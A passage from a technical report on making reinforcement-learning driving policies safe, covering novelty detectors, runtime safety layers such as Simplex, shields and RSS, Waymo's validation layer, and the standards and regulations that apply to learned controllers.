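Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real exits. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, a detector can be wrong in only one of every 360,000 normal seconds. If it were wrong in 1 per cent of normal seconds and its errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would achieve this, since the chance of three consecutive errors would be one in a million. But an odd shadow can confuse a detector for several seconds in a row, and waiting for the third alarm delays the response. Mittag and colleagues averaged scores over 20 steps, which improved AUROC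 by 0.04 but delayed detection.

Combining the detector with an ODD monitor is more promising. Suppose a storm warning raises the chance of being outside the domain to one second in 100. With the same detector, half of the alarms would then be correct. The company could ignore weak alarms on dry days and act on them during storms, although it would then miss a burst water main in good weather.

### Unfamiliar scenes and familiar mistakes

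A detector can respond to a change that has nothing to do with the task. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier work by Rowan McAllister and colleagues, in which a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under a black one. The robot arm also succeeded in 89 of 100 trials with the box near the table's edge. If such a machine stopped for everything unusual, it would be nearly useless and not much safer.

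A policy can also fail on an ordinary input. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) ran VAD, a neural network that plans a car's path from camera images, on recorded scenes that came from the same dataset as its training scenes but were not used in training. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it would have hit another road user whom the human avoided. VAD's plans failed in 1,606 of 5,119 cases.

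Detectors that measured the novelty of the network's features performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.500 for features from the camera images and 0.526 for features from VAD's overhead view of the scene. Most of the failures evidently did not come from scenes that looked unusual. Novelty was more useful for a second network, which maps lanes. The best novelty detector predicted that network's inaccurate maps with an AUROC of 0.729.

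Advani and colleagues also trained monitors on examples of VAD's past failures. The best monitor used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, and scored 0.900. Adding VAD's internal planning features did not improve it. If the car rejected the 20 per cent of plans that the monitor rated riskiest, the failure rate among the rest would fall from 31 to 17 per cent. These figures imply that about 89 per cent of the rejected plans would be failures, but that the monitor would miss 43 per cent of all failures.

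Those alarms are mostly right because failures are common in this test. If one plan in 10,000 were a failure and the monitor kept the same error rates, about one alarm in 600 would be right. The monitor was much weaker at predicting when a plan would pass within a metre of another road user, with an AUROC of 0.703. It scored 0.922 for errors in the car's final direction, but mainly because such errors are more common in turns, and among sharp turns it barely distinguished good plans from bad ones.

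No car carried out these plans, and a path 2 metres from the human's may be safe, so the test does not measure crashes. A better test would run the monitors while the policy drives. *Fail2Drive* (2026) provides pairs of simulated routes that differ only in that one contains an unfamiliar situation. It found consistent failures in seven recent driving models, and researchers could use the same pairs to count a detector's useful and needless alarms.

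### Choosing a response

The car also needs enough time to act. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tested a detector on a simulated driving policy trained by RL, and separated safe drives from those about to end in a collision with an AUROC of 0.961 at a junction. The researchers took the score one second before impact. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), another simulation study, counts a collision as preventable by braking only if the need to brake arises at least

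v/6 + 0.4

seconds beforehand, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 20 metres per second this is 3.7 seconds, and at 30 it is 5.4. One second is enough only below about 8 miles per hour, though an alarm at higher speeds could still make the impact less severe.

Because most alarms are false, the first response should do little harm if it proves unnecessary. If an alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being right, acting on it is worthwhile only when the harm this would prevent is at least 99 times the harm of acting needlessly. Slowing down can often meet this test. Cutting the speed from 20 to 10 metres per second shortens the braking distance on a dry road from about 29 metres to 7, and gives the sensors more time to examine the road ahead. Slowing down is not enough by itself, however, if the car is approaching deep water.

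Rerouting avoids the hazard entirely, but only if the car learns of it before the last turn-off. Asking a remote worker for help suits a car that can wait somewhere safe, but works badly at speed or when many cars ask at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Remote driving also needs a stable connection. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) warns that gaps in network coverage can split the area where remote driving is possible into separate patches.

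Stopping is the usual last resort, but a stationary vehicle can cause a crash. For example, a following driver in fog might see only 100 metres ahead, take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake at 7 metres per second squared. On a motorway at 30 metres per second, this driver needs 109 metres to stop and would hit a car standing in the lane at about 11 metres per second. On a city street at 13 metres per second, the driver needs only 32 metres and could stop in time.

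If the car on the motorway instead slows to 15 metres per second and heads for the next exit, the following driver needs to lose only half as much speed, which requires a gap of about 39 metres. Driving to the exit is better than stopping in the lane if the car can still detect the road and steer reliably. If its sensors have failed, driving on may be worse.

| Place | Reasonable response if the car can still steer and detect obstacles | Hazard of stopping at once |
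|---|---|---|
| City street | Slow down and stop at the kerb | Usually small, unless it blocks emergency vehicles |
| Motorway in fog | Slow down and leave at the next exit or safe refuge | A fast rear-end collision |
| Junction or railway crossing | Clear it, then stop | A collision with crossing traffic |
| Edge of floodwater | Stop before the water, then turn back if the road behind is clear | Small before the water; in it, the car may stall or float |

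When to stop matters as well as where. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues in which safety after a fault depended on when and how the system stopped. Even in the robot-arm experiment, where no traffic was approaching from behind, freezing could have prevented only 27 of the 68 falls with the moving box. After a collision, staying in place can be safer than pulling over, as it would have been when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

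An unfamiliarity score alone is not enough to decide how a system should respond, because it does not identify the cause. On a motorway slip road, mud on a camera and a carnival float on the pavement could produce the same score. The car may need to stop soon if its camera is muddy, but it could slow down and drive past the float.

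## Can fixed safety limits contain a learned policy?

A runtime safety layer is a program that checks whether an action proposed by a learned policy would break a fixed limit, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. The layer accepts or replaces the action, and a simple backup controller takes over if necessary. Because it only checks actions against fixed limits, the layer does not have to decide whether a scene is unfamiliar. It can contain many of the policy's errors, including those that constraints during training failed to prevent, but it does not help with a hazard that it cannot perceive or that its designers left out of the rules.

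### A simple controller behind a complex one

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed so that engineers could try new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them.

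As Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor rejects any command that might take the machine into a state where the simple controller can no longer stabilise it, and allows the rest. It does not have to assess whether a command is a good one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the main controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

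*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the core condition. A set of states is recoverable if the backup, starting from any of them, keeps the machine inside the set and within its safety limits from then on. The monitor has to switch before the machine leaves this set. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with full braking as the backup, the condition is

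d ≥ v² / (2b)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed and b the braking it can rely on. At 20 metres per second with b at 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 50 metres. But if the monitor checks ten times a second, the policy could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the next check. The car would then cover 2 metres and need 51 more to stop, so the monitor has to step in at 53 metres.

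In the original Simplex design, the backup controller kept control permanently once it took over. For a taxi, this could mean ending the trip because of one bad proposal. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for returning control to the neural network and a way to retrain it after an unsafe proposal. Switching back is also risky, because repeated switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable alone.

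The backup also has to keep working when the policy fails. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network under Linux in one isolated part of a chip, and the monitor, backup, sensors and actuators in another. If the network crashes or answers too late, the backup can still act. In tests on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, this design prevented failures caused by the learned part. Both systems are much simpler to monitor than a car in traffic.

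### Shields, reachability and barrier functions

For a car and a wall, the recoverable set follows from one formula. More complicated systems need a general method for finding it.

Shielding starts from written rules. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, express the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car never enters a junction on red". They combine the rules with a simplified model of the surroundings and treat the result as a game, in which the surroundings try to force a violation and the controller tries to prevent one. The states from which the controller can always win form the winning region W. The shield allows action a in state s only if

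F(s, a) ⊆ W

where F(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow. If a car is heading for a cliff, this condition makes it brake long before the edge, because states from which it can no longer stop are outside W. The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real surroundings can do.

A strict shield may block every action when outcomes are uncertain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a risk threshold in a simulated grid with slippery floors and lava. The shield calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above the threshold, which the experiments set at 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava.

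Reachability analysis works with continuous motion. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define a safety value for each state x:

V(x) = max over controls of [min over future times of l(x(τ))]

Here l measures the distance to failure and x(τ) is the state at a later time τ. V is the smallest margin the system will have under the best possible control from now on, and a state is safe if V(x) ≥ 0. For the car and the obstacle, V is d − v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second and a distance of 60 metres, the margin is 10 metres. At the same speed and a distance of 45 metres, it is −5 metres, so the car cannot avoid a collision.

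A related method predicts the set of positions each vehicle could reach in the next few moments. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a safety controller takes over if the controlled car's set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set.

A filter that waits until V reaches zero interferes as little as possible, but it can make the car jerk back and forth at the boundary. Control barrier functions produce a smoother correction. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states, and the filter requires

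dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies this condition.

In the braking example, h can be the same margin, d − v²/(2b). With α(h) = h per second, the condition limits the car's acceleration u to

u ≤ b(h/v − 1)

At 70 metres from the obstacle, h is 20 and the car may hold its speed. At 60 metres, it must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more, and at 50 metres at the full 4. The drawback of this smoothness is that between 70 and 50 metres the filter brakes while the car could still stop in time if it braked later, so it brakes needlessly if the obstacle turns out to be a plastic bag.

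These methods become harder to use as the number of variables grows. Wang and colleagues use five variables to describe a car on a racetrack. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10 billion points, and adding the position, heading and speed of one other car raises this to 10¹⁸. For systems with many variables, they recommend learning the safety function with a neural network, and suggest RL where engineers can run the system but have no equations for it. The safety limit is then a learned estimate, so someone has to verify the network before the formula guarantees anything.

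### A minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids much of this computation by fixing assumptions about other drivers in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They expressed five common-sense rules mathematically, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "be careful of areas with limited visibility". Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is a way to break safety down into conditions that a program can check, more than it is a way of driving.

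For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r, the speed of the rear car
- v_f, the speed of the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the least it will brake afterwards
- B, the hardest the front car might brake

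The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must brake at b or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule will never hit the car in front, provided the front car does not brake harder than B or reverse.

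Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, rear braking of 4 and front braking of 8. Then

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

On a slippery road, the rear car might manage only 2 metres per second squared and the front car 4:

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 110.25 − 50 = 70.5 metres

A layer that still used the dry-road figures would accept a gap of 40.4 metres. In the worst case, the rear car would hit the front car at about 11 metres per second. This would happen even though the layer had enforced its limit perfectly and the mathematics was correct, because the assumption about braking would be false.

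Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet roads, ice and snow, so the car has to determine how slippery the road is before it needs to brake. A patch of ice makes this even harder. If the rear car is on the ice while the front car is on dry tarmac and can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 95.5 metres.

Using the slippery-road figures all the time would be safer but would reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,590 an hour at the dry-road gap of 40.4 metres and about 950 at the slippery-road gap of 70.5 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to move into larger gaps. If someone pulls in 30 metres ahead and keeps the same speed, the dry-road rule still makes the rear car brake at 4 metres per second squared for about half a second.

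RSS also does not rule out crashes. Its inventors point out that a car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent others from hitting it, so they aim for a car that never causes an accident. A car that brakes for a phantom obstacle and is hit from behind may have complied with the following-distance rule, but its passengers can still be hurt.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's cars have a safety layer of this general kind. In December 2025, Waymo described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths its Driver proposes. In August 2026, Waymo called the layer independent and said it checks every path against physical limits and traffic law, acting as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

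The August post also calls the layer "AI-based" and lists RL among its techniques. The layer could still act as a backstop. For example, a learned network could estimate how slippery the road is, and a fixed formula could then reject any path that needs more grip. But the formula would depend on the network's estimate. If the network mistook ice for wet asphalt, the formula would accept a path that the car could not follow.

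The layer's independence depends on what it shares with the Driver. Separate code protects against a programming error in the planner, but not against a mistaken description of the road that both programs rely on. According to the December post, the part of the Waymo Foundation Model that generates paths for the vehicle also generates signals for validating them. If the onboard layer relies on those signals, it may miss some of the Driver's errors for the same reason the Critic may. Waymo does not specify which inputs the layer uses, whether it runs on separate hardware, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

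Waymo's layer therefore seems to differ from the classic Simplex design, whose strength is a part simple enough to verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on an earlier paper by Sha, summarises the argument that reliability depends less on diverse components than on a simple and reliable core. A learned checker can recognise cues that a simple formula would miss, such as a police officer's hand signal, but like the policy, it may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Waymo may well have a simple core beneath the learned parts, but its posts do not describe one.

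### Shields in changed conditions

Researchers have tested shields in simulations where conditions differ from training. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025), Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux trained an RL agent to cross a small grid, then changed the grid. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In another, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third step. Without a shield, the agent hit the obstacles and the gate.

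A plain shield replaced every unsafe move with a stop. This prevented collisions, but the agent stopped at the new obstacles and never reached its goal. The predictive shield instead simulates a few steps ahead, including how the shield would correct each move, and chooses the most promising safe move. The table gives the journey length relative to the shortest possible journey, and the computing time per step.

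| Method | Journey, blocked route | Journey, closed gate | Time per step, blocked route | Time per step, closed gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy retrained on the changed grid | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.72 s | 0.73 s |
| Plain shield | Never arrives | 1.00 | – | 0.75 s |
| Predictive shield, no look-ahead | Never arrives | 1.07 | – | 0.86 s |
| Predictive shield, one step ahead | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.15 s | 0.94 s |
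| Predictive shield, two steps ahead | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.76 s | 0.97 s |

With one step of look-ahead, the agent reached its goal in both tests without retraining, and its journeys were about 6 per cent longer than the shortest. The plain shield did best at the gate because waiting happened to be the right choice. If the gate had stayed closed much longer, the agent would have wasted time waiting.

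The result is encouraging for changes that the shield accounts for. But Jin and colleagues assume a safety controller that already has the correct safe states for the new grid, so the experiment tests how well the agent handles a known obstacle, not whether it can detect one. The computation is also too slow for driving, at least in this form. One step took 1.15 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second would travel 23 metres. Moving obstacles make the problem harder. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, after three steps it could be in any of up to 25 cells, more than half of the grid. A shield that guarantees safety against all of these positions leaves the agent little room to move.

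Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, tested a shield that infers new dynamics from recent movements, predicts the outcome of each candidate action and leaves a larger margin when its recent predictions have been poor. Their simulated robots trained with friction, mass, gravity and other properties at 0.3 to 1.7 times a base value, then were tested with more obstacles and with values as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5 times the base. Combined with a change to the training objective, the shield kept violations low in these tests, and the robots still completed their tasks well.

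The combined method increased the running time of an episode by 5 to 45 per cent. The full safety check ran in 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task, but not every check changed the robot's action, so this range is not a rate of needless braking. Neither study counts how often its shield overrode a harmless action, a number that would matter a great deal to a car's passengers and to the drivers behind it.

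The theoretical guarantee in the 2025 study is also weaker than the word suggests. It limits the average share of steps with a violation to

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds its margin and ε accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. The experiments set δ at 2 per cent. Even if ε is zero, a controller that acts ten times a second could have 12 violations a minute and stay within the limit. When no candidate action looks safe, the shield picks the least bad one, since it has no separate backup. The glucose-control shield described earlier had a similar weakness. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues themselves warn of "false confidence" in such guarantees and recommend using a shield as one safeguard among several.

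### What the guarantee covers

A safety layer guarantees only the limits it enforces. Suppose it enforces a following distance and rejects any path that would hit an object. If a row of cones runs diagonally across a closed motorway lane, with gaps wide enough for a car, the policy may propose to drive through a gap, and neither rule would prevent the car from entering the closed lane.

The layer can only act on what the car perceives. If the cameras miss the cones, the lane looks open. If they detect every cone, the layer may still accept the path, because the car would pass between the cones without touching anything and there is no vehicle ahead. The car would then enter a construction site without breaking any rule. The layer may still brake if it detects a worker on foot, but by then the car is already inside the site.

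The rules also assume that the layer's model of motion is right. Gravel on a half-finished road surface can reduce braking well below b, and the car may then hit a parked lorry that the layer had calculated to be far enough away. Adding a margin helps, but to size it an engineer has to know roughly how bad the surface could be.

An engineer could add the rule "never enter a closed lane", but the safety layer would need a definition of "closed". Cones can close a lane, but they also guide traffic through roadworks, and a police officer may wave cars past a barrier. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) describes how tedious it is to formalise even a simple idea such as "never collide". If the specification is too loose, the only action a program can verify as safe at a junction may be to stand still. Similarly, a rule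 against crossing any line of cones could leave a car stuck at roadworks that other cars drive through.

### Do redundant sensors and checkers help?

To reduce perception errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting each object with at least two independent subsystems, so that a dangerous error requires both to fail. Suppose each subsystem misses a dangerous object in one of every 30,000 hours of driving. If their failures are independent, both fail in one of every 900 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that one subsystem is this reliable takes about 90,000 hours without a miss, and a company can collect that much driving data. Demonstrating the combined rate directly would take 2.7 billion hours.

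The calculation shows how valuable redundancy can be, but it depends heavily on the two subsystems failing independently. If 1 per cent of one subsystem's misses have a cause that also defeats the other, such as heavy snow, both will fail in about one hour out of 3 million, which is 300 times the calculated rate.

Redundancy also helps less with interpreting a scene than with measuring its geometry. In its August post, Waymo says that lidar measures shapes, while cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar can confirm that a cone is there, but it cannot read a closure sign if the cameras fail to. Waymo's cars have cameras, lidar, radar, detailed maps and a validation layer, yet its two freeway recalls of 2026 cover 24 entries into closed lanes. Waymo does not explain in its posts how the validation layer judged those paths. The combination was not enough to prevent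 these entries, but it is unclear which part failed or how many other entries the combination prevented.

A second checker helps most if it uses different information, such as a road authority's list of planned closures. Two learned checkers may add less because they can share errors from their training, as the members of an ensemble can. This could also apply to the safety layer for motorway driving proposed in *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Driving through Reinforcement Learning* (Mirzarazi, 2024), which includes redundant RL agents.

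Adding checkers also causes more unnecessary stops, which are themselves a risk on a motorway. Suppose each of two checkers misses one closed lane in 100 and wrongly stops the car once in 1,000 miles. If either can veto a path and their errors are independent, together they miss only one closed lane in 10,000 but wrongly stop the car about twice in 1,000 miles.

A developer can measure how independent a safety layer is from the policy by running both on the same recorded closures. Suppose each misses 200 out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss about four of the same closures. If both miss the same 150, the layer is catching only a quarter of the policy's mistakes, even if its software is entirely separate. Waymo's two posts do not include a count of shared misses.

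## What do standards and laws require of learned controllers?

Few standards or laws deal specifically with RL. Newer standards and laws call for a safety case, but leave the maker to choose most of the evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company that counts how many closed lanes its RL policy and safety layer both miss seldom has to show anyone the result. In Europe, an authority examines a car before it goes on sale, while US federal law relies mainly on recalls afterwards.

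### What the road-vehicle standards cover

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Each of the main standards for automated driving covers a different part of the problem, as the example of the taxi and the flooded lane shows.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The ratings determine how rigorous the development has to be. The standard covers a camera cable that breaks at the water's edge, but not a policy that mistakes the water for wet asphalt, because in that case the computer is running the network as its makers intended.

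ISO 21448 (2022) covers that second case, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses hazards that come from a system's limitations or from foreseeable misuse when nothing has broken. Engineers look for conditions that trigger a hazard, such as a reflective surface, and try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The standard can require them to search for unknown hazards, but any search could still miss the flood.

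ISO 34503 (2023) defines common terms for describing an ODD by its scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. A company could use them to exclude standing water from its ODD in words a regulator would understand. IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should contain, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but does not set their values. Two companies could therefore use different braking rates in the RSS formula and both conform.

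UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is a standard for the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists topics the safety case must address, including machine learning and departures from the ODD, and calls for independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles, with guidance on training data, testing and monitoring in service. Under this specification, the taxi's makers would have to explain why recordings without floods were good enough.

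All six apply to an RL-trained policy as they would to any other component of the vehicle, but none is specific to RL. Requirements for training data are particularly hard to apply to RL. A policy trained in a simulator produces its data during training, and the data change as the policy improves, so an engineer can't inspect them beforehand as they could a set of labelled photographs.

### Arguing about the reward, the simulator and the policy

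*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, sets out a more detailed method with six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. If the model fails a requirement, the engineers return to an earlier stage.

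AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to RL as AMLAS-RL. The largest change is at the data stage, where engineers write plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of assembling datasets. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see while they build the system.

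The argument about the simulator has to establish accuracy, completeness, relevance and balance. Accuracy means that the simulated vehicle and surroundings behave like the real ones. A simulator that renders floodwater realistically but gives it no depth would fail on accuracy. Completeness means that the scenes cover the conditions of use. Relevance means that the simulated sensor readings match those the policy will receive in service. Balance means that training returns often enough to the situations that matter.

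The engineers record the reward function and any separate cost function in a development log. They also identify early where a safety requirement conflicts with the goal, because a trade-off between the two can go wrong. Imrie and colleagues do not accept a high return as evidence of safety, because the policy may have found a loophole in the reward function. For example, a delivery vehicle might maximise its reward by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. The verification team therefore measures outcomes such as collisions directly.

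Safety evidence for a trained policy needs to cover sequences of actions, because a single action is hard to call safe or unsafe by itself. The verification team tests the policy where it is likely to fail and, if possible, builds a simplified mathematical model of its behaviour. After deployment, a log records the steps that led up to each error.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle trained by RL. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out on at least 60 per cent of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10 per cent of trips.

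| Test | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model based on 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The policy passed every random test but missed two of its three targets when it started near the obstacle, so the method required more work on it. This is a good argument for a separate verification team. However, the first pass could be luck, because with 1,000 trials the 95 per cent interval around 60.2 per cent runs from about 57 to 63. The limit of 20 time steps applies to each trip, and many trips could have exceeded it even with an average of 15.9.

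The paper also contains errors that a safety review should catch. It defines the reward as progress minus a cost and sets the cost of a collision at −10, so, as written, a collision earns 10 points. The formal requirement for reaching the goal mistakenly refers to the collision state, so it would require the vehicle to crash on at least 60 per cent of trips. The results suggest that the experiment used the correct formulas and that both errors are only in the text.

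A more serious limitation is that the demonstration assumes its simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. It therefore omits the argument that the simulator is accurate, which would be the hardest to make for a real car. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

### A safety case for one manoeuvre

To illustrate such an argument, suppose a company has trained a driverless car's policy partly by RL. The company claims that the car, within its ODD, passes no more than one in 10,000 school buses that have stopped with their red lights flashing.

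| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 is strict enough | An estimate of how often a child is crossing, reviewed by an outside authority | A risk to children that the authority will not accept |
| The reward favours waiting | Returns for waiting and for passing, compared over long waits and with traffic queuing behind | Any scene in which passing earns more |
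| The simulator is realistic | Recorded encounters, recreated and compared with the originals | Simulated cameras that see the lights earlier than real ones |
| The policy waits | 30,000 independent, representative encounters without a pass, plus separate tests in rain and glare | Failures that cluster in one condition |
| The car stays put when it cannot read the lights | Tests with dirty lenses, low sun and a partly hidden bus | A car that drives on because it sees no signal |
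| Nothing else overrides the policy | Tests of other driving rules and of wrong advice from remote staff, repeated for every release | A car that moves off to clear the bus's path |
| The claim stays true in service | The proportion of stopped buses passed, from the cars' logs | A proportion above the limit |

The figure of 30,000 encounters comes from the 3/n rule, and those encounters are weak evidence if the simulator is unrealistic. The fifth row extends the argument to the edge of the domain, where the car can no longer perceive what the main claim depends on. The sixth row would have tested for both known causes of Waymo's school-bus violations, which were the remote worker's wrong answer and the conflict between rules. A company that writes such a table before training is more likely to look for these failures, but the table can still be incomplete.

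### Aviation and medicine

Civil aviation authorities normally expect developers to trace each part of an aircraft's software to a written requirement, which is impossible for the individual parameters of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore published guidance on machine learning. The second issue of its concept paper (2024) covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves RL for later. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which starts with supervised learning and requires developers to finish training before the software flies. Neither document provides a ready way to certify an RL-trained flight controller. An engineer can still use optimisation during design and submit a fixed result for testing, as the designers of ACAS X did with their table of advice.

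In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for an intended use, and a significant change to its software normally needs a new submission. Since 2022, the law has allowed makers to get changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA asks makers to describe the changes, provide a protocol for retraining and testing, and assess the risks.

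The maker of an insulin-dosing policy could use such a plan to retrain the policy on more adult patients, provided that each new version passed the agreed tests. Extending the policy to children would normally require a new submission because it would change the intended use. The plan covers changes the maker makes to the device, so if a hospital's patients change while the software stays the same, the maker has to detect the distribution shift through monitoring.

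### Recalls and permits in the United States

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before sale. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests how an automated driving system handles traffic. If a maker establishes that a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, it must report the defect within five working days and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the maker refuses.

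An advantage of this system is that the regulator does not need to know how a policy was trained. Driving past stopped school buses can be a defect whether the cause is RL, imitation learning or hand-written code. But the regulator usually acts after something has gone wrong on the road.

The House of Representatives passed a bill on automated driving, the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. A new House draft with the same name, from early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. In October 2026, NHTSA was still treating safety cases as a subject for voluntary guidance, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The agency is also considering guidance chapters on remote assistance and work zones, and will take comments until at least July 2027.

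States decide who may drive on their roads, and California requires a permit to deploy driverless cars. Since 2018, applicants have had to declare the cars' ODD and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. They must also list conditions the cars cannot handle reliably, such as fog or black ice, and explain how the cars react when they leave the domain. The Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit, and it used this power to ban Waymo's driverless freeway trips. The department can therefore shrink a car's domain within a day, without waiting for a recall. Carrying paying passengers requires a separate permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

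### Type approval and the new UN rules

European countries use type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure for fully automated vehicles. The maker must describe the operational design domain (ODD), and the vehicle must recognise when it reaches the ODD's limits and bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

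On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two nearly identical sets of requirements for automated driving systems. Neither covers driver assistance. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not require members to recognise foreign approvals. A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

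The United States voted for the global regulation, but the vote did not make it American law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and must give notice if it finds that it cannot.

Under the new rules, a maker needs an audited safety management system and a safety case. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road, then monitor its performance in service and report problems. Virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). These criteria matter a great deal for an RL-trained policy, but a simulator can be credible enough for testing and still have flaws that the policy exploited in training.

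Automated driving systems must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver used in Waymo's crash comparison. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each maker may explain how it defines and applies this standard under draft guidance, with no presumption that any one approach is better, so two companies could meet the same requirement with arguments that are hard to compare.

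The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, based on "careful and competent" human drivers. The government can authorise a vehicle that drives itself safely and legally, and a named company is then responsible for how it drives. If the company breaks its obligations, the government can fine it, order changes or suspend the authorisation. Inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. They could examine how a driving policy was trained, which recall reports seldom describe. The government plans to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

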